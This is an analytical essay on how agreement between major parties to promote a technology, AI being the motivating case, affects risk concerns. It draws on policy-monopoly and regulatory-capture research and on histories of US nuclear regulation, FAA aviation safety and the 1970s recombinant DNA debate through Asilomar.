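# What happens to safety concerns when both parties favour the AI industry

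## Promotional consensus and what it can do to risk concerns

A promotional consensus is agreement among the leaders of a country's main parties that a technology and its industry should grow quickly. Leaders in the United States reached one on civilian nuclear power in the 1950s, and something close to one on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and 2024. People who worry about a new technology, whether or not they are well informed, need research money, officials who will listen to them, and a body with the power to act on what they find. All of this is harder to get when both parties want the industry to grow. Their concern may stop getting attention, or the promoters may adopt it and then do little about it. It can also survive if a court, a state legislature or a group of researchers outside the promoters' control keeps working on it. Political scientists have spent decades studying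 why issues have these different outcomes, mostly without AI in mind.

The question matters for AI because leaders and voters have wanted different things. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026), Grossmann asked the Oxford political economist Pepper Culpepper about AI in April 2026. Culpepper answered that leaders on the left and the right did not want to regulate the companies, while majorities of both sides' voters did. He said the leaders expected the companies to solve large problems and feared missing out to China, though he called China a red herring and thought the real worry was an economy that had come to depend on AI investment. His answer describes one moment, and any statement that both parties favour AI needs a date, because the shared enthusiasm of 2023 and 2024 has since given way to party division and public distrust.

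### Three attitudes under one name

"Pro-industry" covers three attitudes that need not go together: wanting more of a technology, wanting the firms that make it to prosper, and opposing rules on them. Someone who wants many more flights may want strict aircraft inspections for that very reason. Governments also favour some firms over others. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary courted German car makers but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, even though the country had built its growth on foreign investment.

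Firms do not always fight regulation. Culpepper told Grossmann that Amazon wrote a privacy bill, which a Virginia legislator then introduced, because weaker state laws would help keep California's strict one from becoming the national standard. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suggested that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the expense of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote this argument in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but think it needs far more evidence, since inertia or public support would explain the silence equally well. So a legislator may vote against a safety rule without favouring the firms, and a rule that the firms support may be weak.

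One also cannot infer public opinion from agreement among leaders. Taeku Lee, Culpepper's co-author, borrows the political scientist V. O. Key's idea of latent opinion, which is discontent that voters hold but that ordinary polling and elections do not reveal. Leaders can agree with one another for years while this discontent persists.

### How a picture and a venue protect each other

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed an influential account of why friendly arrangements for an industry last for decades and then collapse. They argue that no government can consider all its business at once, so most issues go to small communities of specialists, made up of some officials, a few legislators on the relevant committee and the interest groups with most at stake. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call such a community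 a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A monopoly has an institution responsible for the issue and a simple, favourable picture that connects the issue to values most people share, such as progress.

The accepted picture of an issue and the institution that handles it reinforce each other. While people accept the picture, they see no reason to take the issue away from the specialists, who keep describing it in ways that favour leaving it with them. According to Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, they usually describe the problem as largely solved with only the details remaining, as dull, or as too technical for outsiders. A critic who complains within this group faces people who already agree on what the problem is, and wins a small adjustment at most.

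A policy monopoly is easier to build when the public is enthusiastic about a new technology. Nuclear power is the case Baumgartner and Jones studied most fully, but *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) also describes pesticides. In 1957 officials at the US Department of Agriculture persuaded others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly the whole South from the air. Two decades later the public linked pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

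Change usually begins when those who have lost inside the monopoly look for another venue, meaning another institution with power to decide the matter, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. In the 1960s, environmental groups unhappy with a federal regulator's decisions went to members of Congress who had taken no part in the issue. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, which, as Cairney notes, gave the groups better access to another venue, the courts. Each such move brings in people who describe the problem differently, and their description attracts more people. A monopoly that looked permanent can then collapse quickly. Legislators often create new bodies during the burst of attention, and these tend to outlast it.

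A promotional consensus can collapse without an election. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones report in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* that Congress passed more than half of the major US laws of 1947 to 1998 without any change in party control. This offers some comfort to critics who face two parties with the same view.

The account is less useful as a guide to a live case because it explains how a monopoly can fall but not when it will. It is also based on the United States, where federalism and the separation of powers create an unusual number of venues. Baumgartner and colleagues address this concern by pointing to studies of government budgets in other countries, which show the same long periods of stability with occasional large jumps. They infer that the main cause is scarce attention rather than American institutions. Even if they are right, critics in a centralised state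 may have fewer venues to turn to.

### Concentrated gains and quiet decisions

Promoters have a stronger reason to keep control of an issue than most people have to take it from them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why in terms that others have used ever since. He sorted policies by whether their benefits and their costs fall on a few people or on many. Paul Quirk, a former student of his, sets out the four resulting types in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). In client politics, a few people gain a great deal and many pay a little each. A subsidy for an industry usually fits this type, because the firms lobby hard for it and taxpayers hardly notice. A safety rule tends to do the opposite, imposing costs on a few firms and giving everybody a small benefit. Wilson called the politics of such rules entrepreneurial, because somebody has to organise the many who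 benefit.

OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, part of an economics textbook, gives the example of an air-pollution rule that costs ten companies $8 million each and gives every person in the United States $10 worth of benefit. The costs total $80 million and the benefits roughly $3 billion (the textbook misprints this as "trillion"). The benefits are nearly forty times the costs, but each company has 800,000 times as much at stake as each person.

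Wilson did not conclude that industry always wins. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test economists' theories of capture, which he thought misguided. Quirk sees a different gap in Wilson's scheme, which leaves out whether an issue sets liberals against conservatives or divides both camps. Where neither party opposes the industry, anyone trying to organise the many cannot count on an opposition that is already looking for ways to attack the government.

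Public attention also affects these calculations. Culpepper (2010) found in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much voters care about an issue and follow it. The evidence came from rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which few voters follow. Governments hand such issues to committees of experts, many of whom firms have appointed or employ as managers. Culpepper found that groups with less money could win where they drew press coverage. But coverage is limited, and a promotional consensus probably makes it scarcer, since reporters prefer to cover conflict and the parties agree.

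The clearest example of what happens when an issue attracts public attention is the story of Goldman Sachs, which Culpepper told to Grossmann. In 2010 Carl Levin, who chaired a Senate subcommittee with subpoena power, obtained a mass of the bank's emails, in which employees wrote contemptuously about a product they were selling to clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform, but their opposition collapsed within days. They disliked the bill as much as before, but none of them wanted to defend Goldman Sachs on television. By 2018 public attention had moved on, and the first Trump administration exempted more banks from parts of the law. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023.

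Publicity does not always increase support for regulation. In 2015 reporters disclosed that Exxon's own scientists had produced good models of global warming in the late 1970s, though the company later lobbied by stressing the uncertainty of the science. Culpepper and Lee showed accounts of this to people in four countries. Afterwards, British, French and German readers and American Democrats wanted more climate regulation, but American Republicans' views did not change. Climate had become a partisan issue in the United States, and people already knew their party's position.

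### Crowding out, absorption and capture

Critics of an industry tend to call all of its political successes "capture". The word can cover at least three different things, and each needs different evidence.

Crowding out happens when a risk concern loses attention, money or a forum to promotion, even if nobody argues against the concern or dislikes it. By Cairney's account, opponents of pesticides needed about ten years to break down the arrangements that grew out of post-war enthusiasm, and for much of that time their difficulty was getting a hearing at all.

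In absorption, officials formally accept a concern, then hand it to a body or a voluntary scheme that cannot slow the technology. For example, privacy advocates in the Obama administration drafted a bill after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance. Penny Pritzker, then commerce secretary, insisted on close consultation with the affected interests, and Culpepper told Grossmann that this meant the large technology companies. The bill became a plan for self-regulation, which neither the advocates nor the companies wanted, and it died in Congress. The railroad lawyer Richard Olney described the appeal of absorption in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal".

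Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss say an industry captures regulation when its deliberate action consistently turns the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own. The closest they come to a proven American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official complained to a Senate subcommittee that such agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they regulated. Capture can also work by weakening rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

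Preemption, which often comes up beside these terms, is the displacement of state or local law by a federal rule on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used it to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal thrifts. A firm that sells in fifty states may reasonably want one rule, but preemption also limits where people can pursue their concerns. The tobacco settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, and Baumgartner and Jones point out in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that most of the action came from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. A federal law that kept states out could have prevented that.

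### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must first define the public interest in a way that opponents could in principle show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser must also give evidence that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move. Most accusations fail on this last point. Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for generations as evidence of capture, records only the prediction of a lawyer with a stake in the matter. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the editors find proof of the airlines' own role hard to establish.

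Agreement between officials and industry is far from enough to show capture. Firms may benefit from a policy by coincidence, through an agency's mistake, or because a policy that serves the public also serves them. Officials may sincerely believe that the technology is good for the country. Carpenter and Moss state explicitly that a change in the intellectual climate is capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit.

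A promotional consensus also makes the first requirement harder to meet. Engstrom (2013) observes that every claim of capture depends on what policy would have looked like had it served the public, which is difficult to establish. Some would judge the public interest by the repeated decisions of elected majorities, but by that measure a policy that both parties support appears to serve the public. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of statutes, which works well for an old agency but badly for a new technology on which Congress has passed no law. A cost-benefit analysis needs an estimate of the risk, and the size of the risk is in dispute.

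The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases. That risk seems acceptable for a charge that alleges intent, but it makes a failure to prove capture weak evidence that none took place, especially where firms exert influence in private. Crowding out and absorption are easier to establish because neither requires proof of motive. Budgets, hearing records and the legal powers of the body that took over the concern will usually be enough.

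### When a concern deserves to fade

Whenever a concern disappears, the reason may instead be that people investigated it and the evidence weakened the case for it. Some fears about new technologies are wrong, and governments are right to drop them.

The amount of attention a risk receives does not show which explanation is true. Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public interest in a problem rises with alarm, then falls as people realise what a solution would cost, whether or not anyone has solved it. Cairney reports that studies of political agendas keep finding that issues come and go without important changes in the underlying problem. So neither silence about a risk nor a sudden outcry shows whether the risk is real.

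Better evidence comes from how the risk was studied, starting with who studied it. If only the developer or the agency that promoted the technology did, a reassuring answer deserves less weight than the same answer from several groups with different stakes in it. If nobody studied the risk, evidence cannot be why the concern faded, whatever officials said at the time. The same suspicion applies to critics. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists can also bend regulation, for instance because they value safety more than the public does.

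Who paid for the research also matters, but is less decisive. Exxon paid for its own climate models, and according to Culpepper they were as good as anyone's. The problem was what the company later told the public. Public money does not guarantee independence either. ProMarket's article warns that universities rely on both government and corporate support, and during a promotional consensus the government also promotes the industry. It therefore helps to know whether the funder could stop the work or keep the results private, and whether anyone else could repeat the work.

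The most telling sign of whether a concern deserved to fade is whether a bad finding could have changed a decision. That requires someone with the power to refuse a licence, delay a release or order a redesign, and a study that finished before the decision was made. A panel that reports after the investment is complete, to an agency that cannot refuse approval, may do excellent science, but its findings have no effect on the approval. If independent researchers had funding and access, and an authority was ready to act on what they found, the concern probably faded for good reason.

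These facts help determine whether dismissing a concern was justified, which is a separate question from whether the risk was real. Officials can neglect a concern for bad reasons and, by luck, no harm follows. Careful investigators can also miss a harm that takes thirty years to appear.

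## Nuclear power and aviation: one agency to promote and regulate

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors for the first time. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had run the country's nuclear weapons programme since 1947, both to help those companies grow and to keep their reactors safe. This combination of legal duties is called a dual mandate. Arthur Murphy, a lawyer who studied accident liability for an industry group in 1956, wrote that the law made the AEC a "sponsor, participant, regulator, guardian and mediator" (quoted in Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984).

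Walker (1992) reports in *Containing the Atom* that the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power, and the least to regulation. In 1956, the staff who reviewed reactor applications could not do their own research, so they relied for technical evidence on the AEC's reactor development division, part-time outside advisers and the companies that were applying.

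Few of these people saw a conflict. They thought a serious accident would ruin the industry, so they regarded safety research as part of developing reactors. That belief was reasonable, and it gave them a strong motive to prevent accidents, but much less motive to delay a project while they resolved a doubt or to tell the public how bad an accident could be.

In Congress, every atomic energy bill went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. It was the only joint committee that could write legislation, and the rest of Congress usually approved what it recommended. It was also the only committee that oversaw the AEC. Its members fought hard for documents, since the law required the AEC to keep them "fully and currently informed", but they also wanted more reactors built sooner. Baumgartner and Jones use this arrangement as their main example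 of a policy monopoly.

The parties did disagree about who should build the reactors. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build several itself, while the Eisenhower administration preferred private companies. Most of what the public learned about reactor safety in the 1950s came from that dispute.

### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Cisler named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so produces at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Nobody had run a breeder of that size. The AEC had a much smaller one in Idaho. Part of its core had melted during an experiment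 two months before, when an operator misunderstood a signal and lowered the slower set of control rods.

The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported on 6 June that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. They did not call the reactor unsafe, but they doubted that experiments could supply the information before the planned start. One member, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, thought the serious problem was the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always surprise their designers, often through some apparently trivial detail.

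The AEC treated this letter as an internal document. Its conclusions came out because politicians thought the nuclear programme was too slow. In late June a House subcommittee berated Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, about the delays. To show that private companies were making progress, Strauss said that he would attend the groundbreaking for the Fermi reactor on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to permit it. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions aloud to the subcommittee. He wanted its members to restore money they had cut from the AEC's research budget, and the unanswered safety questions helped his case. Michigan's governor then asked for the full letter, and the AEC refused.

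On 1 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They chose not to mention the split in their press release. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

There is a case that the commissioners did not simply put promotion ahead of safety. They had permitted construction only and could still refuse a licence to operate. The company had agreed to carry out many of the tests the advisers wanted. The advisers' chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues a week later that the result was "temporarily a happy solution". Some of the outrage was political, since House Republicans had defeated the Democrats' bill for government reactors only days earlier.

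Still, the decision comes close to absorption. The AEC's staff agreed with most of the advisers' doubts but left the company and the AEC's own researchers to resolve them during construction, and each month of building made a refusal more expensive. Three trade unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, which supports the staff's confidence in the containment building, but the cause was the kind of trivial detail that Brooks had worried about.

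### Price-Anderson and the first accident study

The companies worried that an accident might bankrupt them. Private insurers offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry, but the utilities said this was not enough. General Electric told Congress that without more protection it would stop work on a large plant in Illinois.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear companies' liability for accidents. The government would pay up to $500 million in damages above the private insurance, and no company would owe anything beyond the combined total. The AEC's staff had argued against any ceiling, because nobody could say how large the damage might be. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, chose $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

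Senator Clinton Anderson, who sponsored the bill with Representative Melvin Price, had meanwhile asked the AEC for a proper estimate of the harm a reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven, a government laboratory in New York, delivered the report, known as WASH-740, in March 1957. They considered a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. In their worst case, half of its radioactive material escaped into the air. In the worst weather, this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do about $7 billion of damage, of which the Act would cover a twelfth.

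They found the probability much harder to estimate. Some experts refused to give a number. Those who agreed put the yearly chance of a large release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor, and the study's authors warned that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". They then took the most pessimistic figure and assumed a hundred reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident:

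100 reactors × 1/100,000 per year × 3,000 deaths = 3 expected deaths per year

Spread over the whole population, three deaths a year gave each American about a one in fifty million chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. The arithmetic is fair, but it averages deaths over roughly a thousand years, in one of which 3,000 people die. The average is useful for comparing reactors with cars, though it is little help to an insurer or a town near a reactor that has to cope with 3,000 deaths in one year.

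Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, was the only member of the Joint Committee to dissent. He thought the Act would let companies take risks with other people's lives that insurers would not take with their own money, and he wanted reactors built at isolated sites. He had a point, because a company whose liability is capped has less reason to prevent accidents that would exceed the cap. But a utility without cover could go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing, whereas the Act at least created a fund. Holifield also proposed that an unfavourable report from the safety advisers should block a licence. The House, which could barely keep enough members in the chamber to debate the bill, rejected his amendment and passed the Act on a voice vote.

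Critics of the AEC won three concessions in return. After the Fermi affair, Anderson wanted the advisory committee established by law, its reports published and a public hearing held on every reactor. AEC officials opposed all three proposals for months, saying that publication would make the advisers less candid and that hearings would cause delay. Anderson then added the proposals to the liability bill, which the AEC wanted so badly that it accepted them.

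### The second accident study

In 1964 Holifield asked the AEC to update WASH-740. Officials hoped for better results, since engineers had added safety equipment and gained seven years of experience. But the new plants were several times larger. The Brookhaven scientists now assumed that the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor melted, its safety equipment failed and its containment building had a large hole in it. Such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. An early estimate put deaths at 45,000, and a later one put the damage at $17 billion.

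Walker explains why any result would have embarrassed the AEC. The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in 1967. If the scientists assumed that the safety equipment worked, they would find little damage outside the plant and no obvious reason to renew the Act. If they assumed that it failed, the results would help everyone who opposed a reactor near their home. John Palfrey, one of the commissioners, wrote that because the AEC was considering reactors inside cities, it was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the companies to bear.

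A consulting firm tried to supply a reassuring probability. It counted about 1,500 reactor-years of operation (the years each reactor had run, added together) without a catastrophe, and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. That limit is high mostly because the record was short. If the true yearly chance is *p*, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years is (1 − *p*)^1500, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about one in 500. The firm's experts believed the real chance was much smaller, but they could not show it.

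AEC officials let an industry committee review the drafts, and its members urged them not to publish. In June 1965 the AEC instead sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. It contained no damage figures, only a statement that the consequences could be "substantially more" than those in the first study. Holifield had approved a draft. Ramey, by then a commissioner, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report that the study existed. When David Pesonen, a Californian who had campaigned against a reactor at Bodega Bay, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". Congress renewed the Act for ten years.

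The evidence shows that the AEC shared the new study's findings with the industry while it misled the public about them, and Walker concludes that its commitment to nuclear development damaged its work as a regulator. He does not think that it hid a scientific discovery, since the new study had no better method than the old one and anyone could have guessed that a larger reactor might do more harm. The study's worst case also left out all the equipment designed to prevent it, so the evidence does not show that the AEC suppressed proof of an unacceptable danger. Pesonen published an article about the affair that October, and the AEC released the papers in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit.

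### How the arrangement collapsed

Utilities ordered many large reactors in the late 1960s, and more people learned that they would live near one. Baumgartner and Jones tracked the change in opinion by coding entries in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, along with newspaper articles and records of congressional hearings. Their counts, published in 1993, show that favourable articles about nuclear power outnumbered critical ones through the 1950s. Critical articles overtook them around the end of the 1960s, and hearings became more frequent soon afterwards. The counts cannot show how much of the alarm was justified, though the reactors had become much larger.

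The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) suffered its first serious setback in July 1971, when a federal appeals court in Washington struck down its rules for environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC's rules let its licensing boards ignore most such effects unless somebody at the hearing raised them. The ruling, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, meant that the AEC had to make its own assessment for every plant. James Schlesinger, who became chairman a few weeks later, chose not to appeal, and he told the industry that it should no longer expect the AEC to fight its political battles.

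The next dispute was about emergency cooling. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Small-scale tests in Idaho had gone badly, and critics raised the matter at one licensing hearing after another. The AEC tried to settle it for all plants at once with a national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and ended in July 1973. The hearing let the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group, question the AEC's witnesses for months. Several scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the official standards. The AEC tightened the standards in December 1973.

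By then the AEC's leaders wanted to split the agency themselves. They had already put the regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different building in 1963. According to *Our History*, a short account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the promoting and the regulating. Supporters favoured the split because the AEC's reputation was hurting the industry and because, after the oil embargo of 1973, the government wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy.

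President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the NRC and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). About 6,300 employees went to the research agency and fewer than 2,000 to the NRC. Holifield, who had promised in 1956 to introduce a law separating promotion from regulation, sponsored the bill (White House, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510*, 1974). He was still a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that August (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

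### What separation changed

In 1956 William Mitchell, the AEC's general counsel, and a colleague argued for keeping promotion and regulation in one agency. They said that good engineers would not want to join a body that only regulated, that its staff would lose daily contact with the laboratories, and that nobody would be responsible for weighing the risks of nuclear power against its benefits. A lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff found these arguments persuasive for a young industry but expected them to weaken once reactors were commercial.

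The NRC faced its first large test in March 1979, four years after it opened, when about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. There was no major release of radiation. The accident began with small equipment failures, which the operators misread. The NRC, like the AEC before it, had concentrated on large pipe breaks. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new agency, which is not surprising, since most of its staff had come from the AEC's regulatory side. The NRC afterwards put far more effort into training operators and studying small failures, but that change followed an accident and is hard to credit to the reorganisation.

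Aviation is a cleaner test because Congress changed the agency's legal duty but kept the agency intact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had regulated flight safety since 1958 and also had a duty to promote civil aviation. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed and mislabelled a shipment of oxygen generators, and ValuJet's ramp staff had loaded them into the cargo hold, where they should not have been. Years before, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. The FAA had refused, judging that the cost outweighed the benefit.

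After the crash, officials had also assured the public that ValuJet was safe, then grounded it a month later. In October 1996 Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's list of duties and made safety its highest priority, but the FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who wrote the final text said they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change how the FAA worked.

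The more important change came in 2005. The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees check some designs on its behalf, and it now let the manufacturers choose and manage those employees. Delegation has a real justification, because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. In 2018 a bill in Congress pushed the FAA to delegate more. The House passed it by 398 to 23 and the Senate by 93 to 6, and President Trump signed it on 5 October.

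Twenty-four days later a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft in 2017, so the 2018 law did not cause them. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and many of the FAA staff responsible for approving the aircraft did not know.

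Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it. In 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld information, that its employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on what they knew, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound in principle. Congress sided mostly with the critics in December 2020, when it gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it.

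The FAA lost its formal duty to promote aviation in 1996, twenty years before it approved the 737 MAX. But it shared a weakness with the AEC's licensing staff in 1956, because the people who understood the design worked for those who wanted it approved. Yet American airlines became far safer both before and after 1996. A dual mandate evidently does not prevent a good safety record where crashes are visible and passengers can choose not to fly.

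### Research on agencies with several goals

In a 2009 article, *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber argued that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect those that conflict with its main task and are hard to measure. Safety is typically one of them, because people can count the reactors an agency has licensed but not the accidents it has prevented. Biber did not think that splitting the agency removes the conflict, because somebody still has to choose between more nuclear power and less risk. After a split, the president or Congress makes that choice, or the two agencies fight over it. He saw promise in giving another agency the right to comment on or monitor the first one's decisions.

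Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation at George Washington University, tested the idea in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). Using the government's ratings of federal programmes, he found that agencies that combined regulation with other work performed worse on average than agencies that only regulated. The comparison cannot prove that combining the jobs caused the worse performance. Officials wrote the ratings, and Congress may give several jobs to one agency because the jobs are difficult.

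Carrigan's main case suggests the opposite. The Minerals Management Service both collected money from offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, almost everyone blamed that combination, and the government broke up the agency. Carrigan found that the revenue and safety staff had worked largely apart. He thought weak regulation had more to do with a long-standing desire for more domestic oil, shared by politicians of both parties and much of the public. If he is right, splitting an agency will achieve little while both parties want to promote the industry, because both halves will answer to the same politicians.

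### Can a regulator be too cautious?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the 1974 separation made the regulator too cautious. A regulator takes the blame for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anybody blames it for a plant that was never built. If it isn't responsible for the benefits of nuclear power, it can keep adding requirements without having to justify their cost. That caution can lead to deaths, because a utility that gives up on a reactor may burn coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

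The record fits this argument but does not establish it, because nobody has cleanly separated the effect of regulation from other causes. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for decades. No reactor went through the whole process under the NRC and started up until 2023, when one did at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But orders collapsed just as the NRC opened, when demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. Problems with management and suppliers were also a large part of why construction at Vogtle ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

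Congress accepted a good part of the argument anyway. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the House 393 to 13 and the Senate 88 to 2, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. This makes the regulator responsible for some of the benefits, as Mitchell wanted in 1956. It is not a return to 1954, because the NRC has no duty to finance or advertise reactors.

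President Trump went much further in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months of an application, to reconsider the principle that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and to rewrite its regulations. In June he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. When federal funding lapsed that autumn, the NRC stopped its normal operations. According to a notice on its website, the activities it would continue included work under the order and critical health and safety functions.

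The deadline for the final versions of the new rules was 23 November 2026, so it will be years before anyone can judge their effect from a reactor's safety record. Trump also ordered the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members had doubted the Fermi reactor, to the legal minimum. The law sets a minimum because Anderson put the committee into it in 1957 as a condition of supporting the liability cap.

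## Biotechnology from the 1974 moratorium to industrial policy

The advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor in 1956 became public only because politicians quarrelled. In biotechnology, researchers raised the alarm themselves, before there was much of an industry to promote. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and can often make the protein it encodes.

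In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into the human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that last step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the worry spread. Fredrickson was a participant, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, for most of the dispute. By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing easy, and biologists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, which the Academy then sought from Berg.

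In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily stop experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or that would splice DNA from animal viruses into the DNA that carries genes into bacteria. The committee had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. It also asked NIH to write rules and called an international meeting.

### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

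About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the guests for their expertise in the research, and NIH paid most of the cost. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the scientists that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

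The scientists had little evidence about the risk because they had stopped the experiments that could measure it. They also lacked some of the relevant experience. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that could cause one, they admitted that they had done too little of this work. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed what he called biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

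On the third evening a law professor explained how injured workers might sue, and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to set the rules themselves. The next morning they voted to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions where they guessed the danger was greater. Only four or five people voted against. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

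The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited discussion to laboratory safety. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), by one of the few non-scientists at the meeting, many of the conference's leaders agreed 25 years later that it had succeeded only because of this limit. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that the organisers excluded the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the research.

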